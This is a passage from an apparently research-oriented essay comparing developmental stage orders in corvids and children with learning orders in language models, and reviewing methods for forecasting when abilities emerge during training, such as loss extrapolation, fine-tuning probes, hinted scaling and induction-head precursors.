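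However, Jacobs and colleagues took the stage of each behaviour from the earlier studies, chose only behaviours that adult ravens show, and reported no statistical test of the order. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* describes the comparison as only qualitative. The order of six broad stages is also much easier to match than the order of 15 tasks. *Development of cognition in corvids* (Miller, Claisse and colleagues, 2026), a review of 47 studies, concludes that an animal is unlikely to succeed at Stage 6 tasks before Stage 5 tasks, although it may well master tasks within a stage out of order. But all five of Hoffmann's crows did not follow this order of stages on task 10.

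Species that share a sequence may not all finish it. According to Miller and colleagues, cats and dogs develop object permanence relatively quickly but reliably reach only Stage 5. An observer who watched a puppy pass the first five stages on schedule and predicted the sixth would probably be wrong. Similarly, an AI system's steady progress through the early milestones would not show that the same kind of system can reach the later ones.

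### A shared order without a shared clock

Crows, ravens, magpies and jays all belong to the corvid family, and all have reached Stage 6, but at very different ages. Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that the birds' minds develop in proportion to their bodies. They tested this by dividing the age at each stage by the species' nestling period, the time between hatching and leaving the nest. Their figures for Stage 6 are:

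| Species | Nestling period | Average age at Stage 6 | Age divided by nestling period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurasian jay | 21 days | 7 weeks | 2.3 |
| Carrion crow | 32 days | 13 weeks | 2.8 |
| Raven | 40 days | 14 weeks | 2.5 |
| Magpie | 27 days | 26 weeks | 6.7 |

The ravens took twice as long as the jays, but the first three species roughly align after the division. Miller and colleagues repeated the comparison with more species and found that two parrots followed a similar path relative to the age at which they leave the nest, even though they reached Stage 6 only at 154 and 161 days.

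Suppose that a forecaster knows all this and wants to predict when magpies will reach Stage 6. Crows reached it at about 91 days, with a nestling period of 32 days. For magpies, with a nestling period of 27 days, the prediction is

27 × 91/32 ≈ 77 days

The reported age is 26 weeks. The forecast was wrong by 15 weeks, even though the forecaster had data on a closely related species, the correct sequence of stages, and a rule that works for jays and ravens.

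The magpies may not be as slow as they seem. Hoffmann and colleagues caution that, from task 8 onwards, the magpies took tests only once a week, while the other species took them two or three times a week. The crows needed a median of 13 attempts to pass task 11, which would have taken three months at one attempt a week. The magpies also took the tasks in a fixed order, so none could attempt a Stage 6 task until it had passed task 8, which the crows found harder than most of Stage 6. The age at which an animal passes a test is only an upper limit on the age at which it could have passed, and depends on the testing schedule.

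The forecast remains unreliable even with this explanation. If a change of schedule can more than double the recorded age, aligning dates across species requires using comparable test procedures as well as knowing how fast each species matures. Even crows of the same age, including siblings, differed consistently in how early they mastered the tasks.

Dividing by the nestling period is also possible only because people already know when magpies leave the nest. AI systems have no comparable event.

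### Whether the tests measure knowledge of objects

The main objection to Piaget's tests is that a subject may know where an object is and still search in the wrong place. An infant who has been rewarded for reaching towards place A has to suppress that habit to reach towards place B. Passing might therefore depend more on better self-control than on new knowledge of objects. Miller and colleagues note that infants don't usually search for fully hidden objects until 8 to 12 months, but tests that measure how long infants look at an event suggest that much younger ones expect objects to persist.

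Hoffmann and colleagues favour this reading for their crows, which often hesitated before making the A-not-B error. Ravens also make the error, even though they store a great deal of food. This counts against a rival theory that magpies and jays avoid the error because they store food in many places and have to keep track of it.

Miller and colleagues describe an experiment in which Jelbert and co-authors tested 14 adult New Caledonian crows on the A-not-B task, and all of them failed. The researchers then trained one group to follow food in a human hand and another on a task that required self-control. Only the birds that had learned to follow the hand improved, which suggests that at least some failures come from not knowing what to watch. The result doesn't rule out the self-control explanation for young birds, because adults may already have all the self-control that the task needs.

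Either explanation weakens the case for expecting the same order in machines. A language model answering a written question about a hidden ball doesn't have to restrain a reach or keep its eyes on a hand. If those demands explain why Stage 5 comes late in crows and infants, a machine without them could acquire the same knowledge at a different point in the order. That point could also be later than it is in humans, since many finished models fail infant tests while passing much later milestones.

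### The order in which models and children learn grammar

Grammar is the easiest ability to compare between children and language models, because both learn it from examples of language. In *Language acquisition* (June 2023), Evanson, Lakretz and King trained 48 copies of a small GPT-2 model on the same Wikipedia text, each with a different random seed. Every 100 training steps, they used 96 tests to check whether each copy assigned grammatical sentences a higher probability than ungrammatical ones. The copies tended to learn grammatical skills in a similar order.

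To compare the models with humans, Evanson and colleagues used recordings of 54 Hebrew-speaking children aged 18 months to almost six years. Earlier researchers had looked for certain grammatical structures in those recordings, and only three of the tests matched any of these structures well. Children first produce simple sentences ("The boy sang"), then questions ("What sound does a cow make?"), then sentences with relative clauses ("The boy that I saw sang"). Of the 48 models, 46 learned the corresponding skills in the same order.

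Three items can be arranged in six ways, so about 8 of 48 models would match the children's order if each had a random order. Evanson and colleagues calculate an extremely small probability of getting 46 matches by chance. But that calculation treats the models as independent, even though they had the same design and training text. If they shared an order for reasons unrelated to how children learn, that order would still have a one-in-six chance of matching the children's, and nearly all the models would then match. Training more copies would not reduce that chance, which depends on the number of structures compared.

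The match is also weaker because it depends on the pass mark. A model counted as having learned a structure once it got 55 per cent of answers right, when guessing would get 50. When Evanson and colleagues instead set the mark at 90 per cent of a model's final accuracy, agreement in simple sentences was among the last structures the models learned, and a much harder type of question was among the first. They suspect that models passed some low marks by luck.

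The models may not have acquired the third structure at all. In "The cat of the lady is hungry", a model can choose "is" correctly by matching it to the nearest noun, "lady", instead of the subject, "cat". This shortcut gives the wrong answer when the two nouns differ in number, and on relative clauses of that kind the models did no better than chance. A larger GPT-2 model, trained on far more text, scored above 75 per cent on such sentences.

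The models also improved on the early, middle and late tests from the first few hundred training steps, though at different speeds, so one stage did not have to finish before the next began. A forecaster who saw a model pass the early tests would learn little about when it would start improving on the late ones, because it would already have started.

Rossi, Formichi and colleagues (2025), in *Acquisition in Babies and Machines*, made a wider comparison in Italian. They wrote 8,900 sentences of 17 types and grouped the types into stages by when children acquire them. They then measured the perplexity of four models on the sentences, which is higher when a model predicts a sentence less well. If the same types are difficult for models and children, perplexity should rise from one stage to the next.

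It did so in all four models. The largest, Minerva, with 7 billion weights, averaged 32 on the first stage, 41 on the second and 49 on the third. NeTS-3M, a small model trained only on speech addressed to children, averaged 34, 62 and 65. Rossi and colleagues followed only NeTS-3M through training. The gap between its second and third stages narrowed during training, while the first stage remained clearly the easiest.

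The match was much worse for individual sentence types. Children learn "why" questions late, but all four models predicted them very easily, with a perplexity of about 30. Simple sentences with an object, which children learn in the first stage, had a higher perplexity of about 52. Perplexity is also an indirect measure of acquisition, because even a familiar construction can be hard to predict if many different words could fill it.

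Researchers disagree about the human order. Rossi and colleagues took the three stages from a theory called Growing Trees, which puts ordinary questions after simple sentences. A rival two-stage theory puts both in the first stage. Only the Growing Trees stages predicted the models' scores significantly better than chance, so a researcher who started from the rival theory might have concluded that models don't follow the human order.

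These studies also leave open how much text corresponds to a given age. Rossi and colleagues treat the 3 million tokens that NeTS-3M read as roughly what a four-year-old has heard. *Filling in the Mechanisms* (2026) uses a model trained on about 100 million words, intended to match what an English-speaking child hears by about age 12. At a constant rate, that child would hear about 33 million words by age four, about eleven times Rossi and colleagues' figure for Italian.

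### Reasoning and school mathematics

General intelligence requires much more than grammar. In July 2024, Shah, Bhardwaj and Varma (2024), in *Development of Cognitive Intelligence in Pre-trained Language Models*, tested 1,232 Pythia checkpoints on four abilities:

- Number sense: people take longer to say which of two numbers is larger when the numbers are close together, so the researchers checked whether the model represented close numbers as more alike.
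- Grammar: the model had to prefer the correct sentence in each pair.
- Concepts: people consider a pigeon a more typical bird than an ostrich, and the model's ranking should agree with theirs.
- Fluid reasoning: the model had to complete patterns from a standard intelligence test, rewritten as text.

All four abilities improved mainly between 100 million and 20 billion tokens, which Shah and colleagues call a window of maximal alignment to human development. Grammar improved most between 250 million and 7 billion tokens, and fluid reasoning between 1 billion and 20 billion. This is the same order as in children, who master most of their language before school and keep improving at fluid reasoning through adolescence.

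Shah and colleagues describe the match as weak, with good reason. The two windows overlap from 1 billion to 7 billion tokens. The comparison covers only two abilities, so a random order would match half the time. The researchers tested no children and relied on general knowledge of when these abilities develop.

The phrase "maximal alignment" is also an overstatement. Scores for number sense and concepts became unstable after the window, but scores for grammar and fluid reasoning kept improving, so those two abilities matched people's most closely later in training. Some matches were weak even at the end of training, when the largest Pythia model's rankings of typical category members had an average correlation of only 0.29 with people's rankings.

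The window also doesn't correspond to a child's age. Grammar began to improve quickly at 250 million tokens, well beyond the 100 million words that a child is estimated to have heard by age 12. *CogLM* (2024), a test based on Piaget's theory, nevertheless rates GPT-4 as comparable to a 20-year-old. It examined only finished models, so it can't show whether GPT-4 resembled a five-year-old and then a ten-year-old during training.

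School mathematics is taught in an explicit order, which makes it useful for this comparison. In *MathCAMPS*, Mishra, Poesia and colleagues (2024) generated 4,900 problems covering 44 skills from the Common Core, the curriculum that most American states use from kindergarten to eighth grade. They tested finished models and used Pythia's checkpoints to study when particular skills develop.

The finished models were generally less accurate on problems from later grades. Average accuracy was 87 per cent on kindergarten problems, 70 per cent on fourth-grade problems and 38 per cent on eighth-grade problems. Across the nine grades, the rank correlation between the school order and the models' order of difficulty is about 0.88. But all 22 models with published scores did better on sixth-grade problems than on either fourth- or fifth-grade problems. They averaged 78 per cent on sixth-grade problems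 and 59 per cent on fifth-grade problems.

Children usually encounter fifth-grade material before sixth-grade material, whatever its difficulty, because teachers decide the sequence. The order of a curriculum therefore partly reflects how adults choose to teach, and there is no reason to expect a model that reads all of the material in random order to learn it in that sequence. The 44 skills also make up only about a fifth of the curriculum for these grades, and exclude skills that depend on visual reasoning or on explaining a concept.

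### Word forms, word meanings and lost abilities

Turner's first example of a regular order was that language models seem to learn syntax before semantics. Results from 2026 partly support him, but they also suggest that models and children differ on this point. Shirin Abkenar and colleagues found that Pythia's knowledge of word forms levelled off between 1 billion and 10 billion tokens, while its internal representations of words stabilised only after 100 billion. In Olmo 3, knowledge of word forms levelled off between 10 billion and 100 billion tokens, and the representations stabilised after about 2 trillion.

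Children begin in the opposite order. Evanson and colleagues note that infants learn frequent words within their first year, before they produce even basic sentences at about 12 months. A child who knows what "dog" refers to may not yet add an "s" to make it plural. The comparison isn't exact, because a model's representation of a word can keep changing after the model has learned to use the word well. But it would not be surprising if models learned grammatical patterns first and children learned meanings first, since an infant learns "dog" around dogs, while a text-only model has only the surrounding words.

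Other evidence is more favourable to a shared path. The 2025 review by Kendiukhov describes research that compared model checkpoints with recordings of brain activity. Early in training, the models' internal features resembled those found in children's brains, and later they included features identifiable only in adults. Kendiukhov suggests that the layered structure of language may push any learner along a similar path. But even if learners generally move from simple features to complex ones, they could still acquire particular abilities in different orders.

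A model trained on a childlike amount of language can also lose abilities during training. *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (2025) follows a small model trained for ten passes over 10 million tokens of dialogue. On a grammar test built from words that children hear, its score improved until the third pass and then fell. On another set of grammar tests, its score rose above 60 per cent at around 7 million tokens and then declined. Only its scores on dialogue improved steadily. Children are expected to keep passing an item on a milestone chart once they have passed it, but a model like this one could later fail items it had passed.

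Even a close match between a child's learning curve and a model's would be only a correlation. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026) argues that researchers should test for a common cause by changing the training text, its order or the model's design, and checking whether development changes as their theory predicts.

*Cross-Linguistic Effects in Bilingual Phoneme BabyLMs* (2026) comes close to such an experiment. Each model learned German, Swedish, Persian or Basque before English, with all text written as speech sounds. The model that began with German was the most accurate on English grammar for much of the later training, and the one that began with Swedish was generally more accurate than the Persian and Basque models. The results included a brief head start on one feature of grammar, which is consistent with what researchers have seen in bilingual children.

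That experiment concerns how fast models learn, which can change without changing the order in which they acquire abilities. Still, it is consistent with Turner's caveat that development depends on the data. A direct test of a shared order would compare children whose early experience had led them to acquire two abilities in an unusual order with models given the same kind of experience. If the models also acquired the two abilities in that unusual order, the resemblance would be much harder to attribute to chance.

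## Forecasting when an ability will appear in a run

Even a reliable order of abilities would only identify which one comes next. Predicting when it will appear requires a measurement that changes beforehand, and by a known amount. Most studies of emergence describe finished runs, and even Liu and colleagues' method for filling in a missing learning curve works only on existing checkpoints.

A forecast's lead time is how long before the event it is made. A useful forecast gives an interval, such as "between steps 22,000 and 27,000", along with how often such intervals are right. Forecasters also need to know the false-alarm rate, which is the share of runs without the ability in which the method predicts it anyway. This rate matters because a method could achieve long lead times and never miss an ability by predicting at step 1 that every ability will appear.

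*Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) gives an example from text generation, where a model sometimes gets stuck repeating itself. A detector that monitored the internal activity of one model, Mistral, caught 99 per cent of these loops. But it raised alarms no more often just before a loop than earlier in the text, so it gave no useful warning.

### Extrapolating the loss

The most common forecasting method has two steps. Forecasters extend the loss curve to a later point in training or to a larger model, and then convert the predicted loss into a task score. A typical formula for the conversion is

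*y* = *a* *e*^(*cx*) + *b*

where *x* is the model's prediction error on a held-out text, *y* is its score on the task, and *a*, *b* and *c* are constants fitted to earlier results.

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 of them, or 39 per cent. On the rest, scores got worse as the loss improved, rose and then fell, varied too much to predict, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then jumped. The jumps are the hardest problem for forecasting when an ability will appear, because scores that stay flat at chance level give no sign of what follows.

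The pattern also depended on the details of the experiment. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, scores rose and fell in one research group's models but improved steadily in another's, although both groups used some of the same training text.

A single run should be easier to predict than a collection of different models. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026), models with the same loss have about the same abilities if their pretraining data is the same. For example, in a toy memory task in *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025), one ability appeared at a loss of about 0.065 in models of every size, and another at just over 0.1. This correspondence between loss and ability no longer holds if developers change the training text partway through a run, as NVIDIA did when it switched to higher-quality text. Forecasters also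 can't know the loss at which a new ability will appear until some model has reached it.

Predictions of the loss itself become less reliable the further they extend beyond the data. When Lourie and colleagues fitted the same kind of curve to separate samples of small models, the curves agreed near the data but diverged further out. A close fit to existing results also doesn't guarantee accurate predictions. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports that two-step methods often fitted the existing data better than direct extrapolation of the scores, but predicted new results worse.

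One remedy is to use more information than the average loss provides. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) proposes a small network that uses a model's loss on each token and its past test scores to predict a range of likely scores later in the same run.

Another approach is to use a measure closer to the task. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) measured how well models predicted each token in expert solutions, for example how often the correct token was among their top five guesses. A model that can't yet solve a problem may still predict parts of a written solution, so this measure can improve while accuracy is at chance.

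Patel and colleagues used the first 80,000 steps of Olmo 3's 7-billion-weight model to predict its accuracy on ten multiple-choice tests at step 1.4 million, about 18 times as far into the run. Their average error was 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for a forecast from loss and 5.5 for one from the number of steps. However, one of the simpler forecasts was more accurate on five of the ten tests. On a set of easy science questions, their forecast was off by 4.9 points and the forecast from loss by only 0.1. The experiment covered one model, and it predicted scores at the end of training, not when a model would first pass a test of an ability it completely lacks.

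### Revealing an ability early

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, tried to predict abilities for which every available model scored at chance. They found that fine-tuning a model on examples of a task made the ability appear at a higher loss, and therefore earlier in training. More examples brought it forward further. Their method was to work backwards from this effect:

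1. Take checkpoints that fail the task and fine-tune copies of them on different numbers of examples.
2. For each number of examples, *D*, find the loss *E* at which scores begin to rise above chance.
3. Fit the curve *E*(*D*) = *k*(log *D*)^α + *C*, where *k*, α and *C* are constants.
4. Extend the curve down to the handful of examples that a user might put in a prompt. This gives the loss at which the ability should appear without fine-tuning.

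The researchers fitted the curve to checkpoints of a model with 3 billion weights and compared its predictions with the results of models with 7 and 13 billion weights. On all four tests, the predicted loss was within 0.1 nats of the actual loss. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and MMLU, a large set of exam questions, the forecasts worked with about a quarter of the computation needed for the ability to emerge. On the other two tests, they needed about half.

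A fourfold forecast gives a long warning: if a model's size is fixed, computation grows in proportion to the number of tokens, so an ability due at 400 billion tokens would be predictable at about 100 billion. But forecasts sometimes failed even within that range. One forecast for the mathematics problems failed although forecasts from both earlier and later checkpoints succeeded. Every ability in the main experiments eventually emerged, so Snell and colleagues could not measure false alarms. They also predicted that models in Meta's LLaMA 2 series would begin to solve a difficult set of programming problems at about 325 billion weights, but they had no model of that size to check this against.

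Later work made the test easier instead of training the model on it. In *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026), models saw part of a worked solution before answering. Models trained with fewer than 10²² operations scored no more than about 2 per cent on GSM8K without help, but a model trained with 9 × 10¹⁸ operations scored above 7 per cent when it saw half the words of the solution. More help and more training raised scores in similar ways, so the researchers could fit one formula to both and use it to predict a larger model's score without help.

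In the most accurate version, a stronger model that had the solution also helped choose each token. Using models trained with at most 10²⁰ operations, van Adrichem and colleagues predicted the score of a model trained with a thousand times as many. Their prediction was within 3 points of the actual score of 25.9 per cent, while a standard curve was 13 points too low. Across several model families and tests, hints in the prompt reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

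This is a large improvement on the 2024 results, though it concerns separate models rather than checkpoints within one run. It also required training with more than one seed at each level of computation. With only the original seed, the average error of the most accurate version rose from 3.3 to 10.2 points. The main results also leave out tests on which every model scored zero without help. Those tests are no use for measuring errors in a score, but they are where false alarms would occur.

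### Induction and its precursor

Another approach is to watch for a precursor, a measurable change inside a model that comes before the ability. The best-studied precursor is that of induction, the ability to continue a repeated sequence. Given A B C A B, a model capable of induction predicts C. *Understanding AI from the Inside* explains that early in training, the first A B does not affect the prediction.

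Induction depends on two attention heads, components that determine which earlier tokens influence the processing of the current one. *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models* (2025) describes them as a two-layer circuit. When token C follows token B, the previous-token head in the first layer attends to B and adds to the model's representation of C the information that it followed B. When B appears again, the induction head in the second layer attends to that earlier C and raises the probability that C comes next. The previous-token head forms first, as it did in the small transformer that Hoogland and colleagues studied.

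In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) tested whether the formation of a previous-token head could predict when induction would emerge. Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers, differing only in their seeds, on an artificial language with repeated passages. Induction counted as having emerged when repetition lowered a model's loss on random sequences by at least 2 nats at two evaluations in a row. An alarm predicting induction went off when the strongest previous-token head in the first layer reached a score of 0.10.

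Induction emerged between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The models that formed the precursor earlier also acquired induction earlier, with a rank correlation of 0.977. The precursor appeared a median of 975 steps before induction, or about 15 per cent of the training needed for induction to emerge.

Howe compared this with an alarm based on the training loss, choosing the best threshold with hindsight. The loss ranked the 30 models with the same correlation, 0.977, but its alarm came a median of only 50 steps before induction emerged and, in the worst case, 25 steps after. The correlations alone would make the two methods look equally good, although the loss mostly detected the ability as it arrived.

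Howe used 15 of the runs to set an interval 300 steps wide, and it contained the true emergence time in all 15 of the others. This is precise, but the emergence times didn't vary much. Anyone who knew the earlier results could have correctly predicted before training that induction would emerge between steps 5,500 and 7,500 in all 30 models. The precursor narrowed the range from about 1,750 steps to 300, but only once a run was about 85 per cent of the way to emergence.

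### Runs in which induction could not form

To measure false alarms, Howe needed runs in which induction would never appear. Howe trained ten more models on the same language without repetition, so there was nothing for induction to predict. Another five models had only one layer, which is too few for the two heads to work together. The precursor gave no false alarms in these 15 runs. In the ten runs without repetition, its score never rose above 0.061.

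That test was fairly easy to pass because the next token in this language depended only on the current one, so without repetition there was no benefit in attending to the token before it. Howe changed the language so that the next token also depended on the previous one. This made the previous-token head useful even without induction, and it formed in all ten runs in which induction could not form. The simple precursor therefore gave a false alarm in each of these runs, at steps ranging from 650 to 4,400.

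The solution was to wait until the precursor and a small improvement in copying appeared at the same evaluation. Neither sign was reliable alone, since the copying signal also gave premature alarms in two runs out of ten. Requiring both produced no false alarms in the ten runs where induction was blocked. In ten runs where induction could form, the order of the alarms exactly matched the order of the emergence times, with a median lead of 1,900 steps.

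Ten runs without a false alarm are limited evidence, because a method with a true false-alarm rate of 20 per cent would have none in ten runs about 11 per cent of the time. Howe reports no false alarms in 33 blocked runs across all the experiments when using the right signal for the language, but a method with a true rate of 5 per cent would match that about 18 per cent of the time. The altered language also gives reason to doubt that the simple precursor would work alone on ordinary text, where a previous-token head has many uses besides induction.

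### From a fixed delay to a ratio

Howe's first rule predicted that induction would emerge 825 to 1,125 steps after the precursor. It was right for all ten new models in a test with a wider network and less repetition, and for nine of ten in a test with a new language of the original kind. But halving the learning rate or the batch size made the delay about 2.3 times as long, so a rule based on a fixed number of steps would no longer work.

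The ratio between the two times was much more stable. Across 80 runs with various settings, the precursor formed at a median of 84.3 per cent of the time to induction. Since 1/0.843 is about 1.19, the rule became

emergence step ≈ 1.19 × precursor step

with an interval from 1.11 to 1.36 times the precursor step. For a precursor that appears at step 20,000, the forecast is:

| Estimate | Calculation | Predicted step |
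|---|---|---|
| Earliest | 1.11 × 20,000 | 22,200 |
| Central | 1.19 × 20,000 | 23,800 |
| Latest | 1.36 × 20,000 | 27,200 |

Induction is expected to emerge 3,800 steps after the precursor appears, though the gap could be anywhere from 2,200 to 7,200 steps. So if the precursor has not appeared by step 20,000, induction should not emerge before about step 22,200.

Howe chose the interval to cover almost the whole range seen in the 80 runs, then tested it on five new models at a different learning rate, and it was right for all five. Nobody knows why the ratio is so stable, so it is hard to judge when it might change. The example above assumes that the ratio holds for longer runs than those in Howe's main set, where every model acquired induction by step 7,400.

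In public language models, Howe could confirm the order but not the ratio. The precursor came first in all seven series of checkpoints, from Pythia and two generations of OLMo. In OLMo 2, the precursor was present at 1 billion tokens but induction was not. Induction had appeared by the next checkpoint, at 21 billion tokens, so the delay could have been almost any length up to 20 billion tokens.

The forecasting rule therefore covers one ability, in small models, with a precursor that researchers already knew. Forecasting without a known precursor is difficult. Howe tried a statistical signal that required no understanding of the mechanism, in separate experiments on networks that memorise their training examples long before they learn the general rule. The signal at first seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning, but in a planned follow-up it gave false alarms and turned out to respond largely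 to Howe's own changes to the training.

### Predicting induction from the training settings

Some of the timing is predictable before training starts. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, varied the batch size *B* (the number of sequences in each training step) and the context size *C* (the number of tokens in each sequence). They found that induction heads began to form after about

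*U* = *e*^13.26 / (*B*^0.37 *C*^0.62)

steps. Model size made no significant difference. Across models with 50 million to 7 billion weights, the predicted and observed numbers of tokens correlated at 0.986.

According to this formula, doubling the batch size makes induction appear after about 23 per cent fewer steps. But each step then uses twice as many tokens, so the model processes about 55 per cent more tokens before induction appears.

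Pythia's batches contain 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens each, for which the formula gives about 390 steps, or 820 million tokens. Howe found almost no induction in the Pythia models at 1.07 billion tokens and strong induction at the next checkpoint tested, at about 2.1 billion. The formula's estimate was early by less than a factor of three, and part of the gap may be because the formula estimates when the change starts. This is impressive for a calculation that anyone can do before training. The error also shows that a correlation of 0.986 is compatible with sizeable errors when the settings differ by factors of thousands.

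The formula gives the same prediction for every seed, so it can't distinguish between Howe's 30 models, whereas the precursor can. It also assumes that induction heads will form. Aoyama and colleagues found that they didn't form in models with a context of 16 tokens or fewer. In artificial text, they formed only if pairs of tokens recurred often enough and the first token of a pair predicted the second reliably enough.

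### Abilities that emerge at random times

The timing of induction may be unusually regular. In Howe's main experiment, the slowest model took only 31 per cent longer to learn it than the fastest. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* reports much less regular timing on tasks that included continuing a repeated list of numbers and completing a pattern. It covers ten Pythia runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. Models of the same size acquired the same ability at very different points in training, and some of the smaller ones never acquired it. Larger models generally acquired abilities earlier and more reliably. At each size from 160 million weights up, all ten runs learned to continue the list.

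The probability of the right answer stayed very low until just before the ability appeared, so it gave no useful warning. The researchers found part of the cause by copying attention patterns from the first successful checkpoint into the one before it, which gave the earlier checkpoint most of the ability. Those patterns had formed in the same interval as the ability, so on this evidence they help explain why it appeared but can't be used to predict it.

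Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* that forecasters should predict both the probability that a run succeeds and the performance of a successful run. They made 80 versions of a language model with half a billion weights, each with new random weights in its final layers, and trained them further on a mixture containing 10 per cent exam questions. Some versions scored close to zero because they didn't answer in the multiple-choice format, while the others scored at least 25 per cent, the score expected from guessing. The versions still fell into two groups when the researchers measured loss instead of accuracy, so the scoring rule hadn't created the split. All versions of a model three times as large learned the format.

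Suppose that 60 out of 100 runs acquire an ability and that half of those 60 do so by 200 billion tokens. A forecast of "200 billion tokens" omits the 40 per cent chance that the ability never appears. Of the 70 runs that reach 200 billion tokens without the ability, 30 will still acquire it. A run at that point therefore has about a 43 per cent chance of success, down from 60 per cent at the start, and the forecaster should report this drop as well as moving the date back.

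### Abilities that disappear later

Emergence time is when a model first reaches a pass mark, so a forecast of it can be correct even if the model has lost the ability by the end of training. Li and Sreedhar (2026), in *Natural Ungrokking*, followed a small model as it learned which pronoun goes with a name. After "Sue cried because", the model should assign a higher probability to "she" than to "he". By step 925 it did so in 94 per cent of test sentences, but by step 3,500 it did so in almost none.

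The training text still contained evidence for the rule, and the model still chose "he" after "Tom cried because". But the model's general preference for "he", the more common pronoun in the text, had become stronger than the effect of the name. The loss curve didn't show this change. The internal balance between the two tendencies reversed within 100 steps of the collapse, so monitoring it wouldn't have given much warning either.

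A better predictor was how often the training text demonstrated the rule. Models trained on simple stories, where examples were common, kept the rule in all nine runs. Li and Sreedhar also tested public checkpoints and found that the smaller Pythia models learned the rule and then lost it, while the model with 410 million weights kept it.

Other abilities can fade as well. Howe found that a Pythia model with 70 million weights lost much of its induction late in training. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) describes experiments by Singh and co-authors in which a model learned to work out answers from examples in its prompt, then stopped doing so after enough further training. To know what a finished model will be able to do, a developer therefore has to forecast whether each ability will last and keep testing for it after it appears.

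### Forecasting with one large run

A company training its largest model usually does so only once. It has no other seeds to compare and no copies in which it has deliberately blocked an ability. The available methods differ in how well they suit this situation:

| Method | What it requires | How far ahead it has worked | Tested where the ability could not form? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following expert solutions (Patel and colleagues) | Expert solutions | 18 times as many steps, in one run | No |
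| Fine-tuning (Snell and colleagues) | Training examples for the task | About 4 times the computation | No |
| Hints (van Adrichem and colleagues) | Worked solutions | 1,000 times the computation, across separate models | No |
| Precursor (Howe) | A known precursor | About 1.2 times as many steps | Yes, in 33 runs |

Only one of the methods has a measured false-alarm rate, and it gives the shortest warning. A cautious developer could use hints or fine-tuning to make an early, uncertain estimate, then use a precursor to narrow it.

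The company could predict its loss with reasonable confidence, and probably also its scores on many tests that the model already partly passes. For a harder task with worked solutions, it could give hints to early checkpoints or fine-tune copies of them without disturbing the main run. It could also watch for a known precursor, and calibrate that warning sign by training small models on the same text, including some in which it had blocked the ability. Howe considers a library of such blocked runs the most practical part of this work for developers to adopt. But an interval calibrated on small models applies to a large one only if the ratio is the same at both sizes, which Howe didn't test.

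It is impossible to tell from a single run how much of the result is due to chance. Larger models acquire a given ability more reliably, which is somewhat reassuring, but this evidence comes from abilities that some smaller models also have. An ability that no smaller model has may be as uncertain for the largest model as continuing a list of numbers was for a model with 14 million weights.

The company also has little basis for forecasting an ability that has no known precursor and no easier version that weaker models can pass. General intelligence is the extreme case. Researchers know of no precursor for it and have no earlier runs in which it emerged, so they can't calculate a ratio like Howe's 1.19.

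## Allowing for what is learned after pretraining

A model still learns a lot after general pretraining. Developers usually continue with mid-training, in which the model still predicts the next token, but on selected text with more mathematics, code and worked reasoning. They then fine-tune it on example answers and often use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and a program rewards correct solutions. The finished system can also write thousands of tokens of reasoning before it answers and use tools such as a search engine.

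A curve from general pretraining checkpoints includes none of these later gains. A forecast based on it may therefore place a milestone much too late, or predict that the model will never reach it.

### How much a pretraining curve can miss

*ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on an open Chinese model with 7.4 billion parameters, gives figures for several of these stages. The developers used 4.19 trillion tokens for general pretraining and about 0.6 trillion for mid-training. They tested 54 checkpoints from general pretraining without training them further. Accuracy on MMLU's exam questions averaged 56.9 per cent at around 2.5 trillion tokens and only 59.5 per cent at the end of general pretraining. A forecaster who extended that curve would have expected little more improvement.

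The developers also took checkpoints from both stages, briefly fine-tuned each on the same examples, and tested them. The last column of the table gives the finished model's scores.

| Test | End of general pretraining, briefly fine-tuned | End of mid-training, briefly fine-tuned | Finished model, reasoning at length |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 35.8% | 74.1% | 97.1% |
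| HumanEval+ (short programs) | 43.3% | 73.8% | 90.2% |
| IFEval (following exact instructions) | 29.6% | 72.6% | 75.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 44.2% | 72.6% | 73.9% |

Mid-training doesn't account for the whole difference between the first two columns, because the final checkpoint went through the fine-tuning examples three times and the earlier ones only twice. The extra pass probably explains only a small part of a 30- or 40-point gain. Still, the checkpoint 77 per cent of the way through mid-training would have been a fairer endpoint, because it also had two passes.

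At the end of mid-training, the four scores were within two points of each other. Full fine-tuning and long reasoning then raised the mathematics score by 23 points and the MMLU score by about one. With a pass mark of 80 per cent, the model would have failed all four tests after mid-training, and the finished version would have passed only mathematics and programming. Nobody could have predicted from the mid-training scores which tests it would pass first. The finished version in the table had not been through reinforcement learning, which could have separated the scores further.

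Tools add abilities that a text-only test can't measure. In one of the team's tests, the model had to find a function in a compiled program from a description, using software that translates machine code back into a readable form. It succeeded on 31 of 50 tasks, while Qwen3-8B, a model of similar size, succeeded on 6 with the same software, so a model must also be able to use the tools it has. A milestone therefore has to specify which tools the system may use and how much reasoning it may write.

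### Brief fine-tuning as a probe

Brief fine-tuning is meant to separate a checkpoint's knowledge from its ability to answer in the required form. As in Snell and colleagues' forecasts, the researcher fine-tunes a copy of each checkpoint, but here every copy gets the same examples and the aim is to measure the checkpoint itself.

The probe can also underestimate a checkpoint's ability. At the end of general pretraining, the ZGCM model averaged 59.5 per cent on MMLU without fine-tuning and 44.2 per cent after fine-tuning. The two tests may have differed in questions and format, since the first used only 1,425 questions. The fine-tuning may also have done some harm. Recording both scores at every checkpoint is safer.

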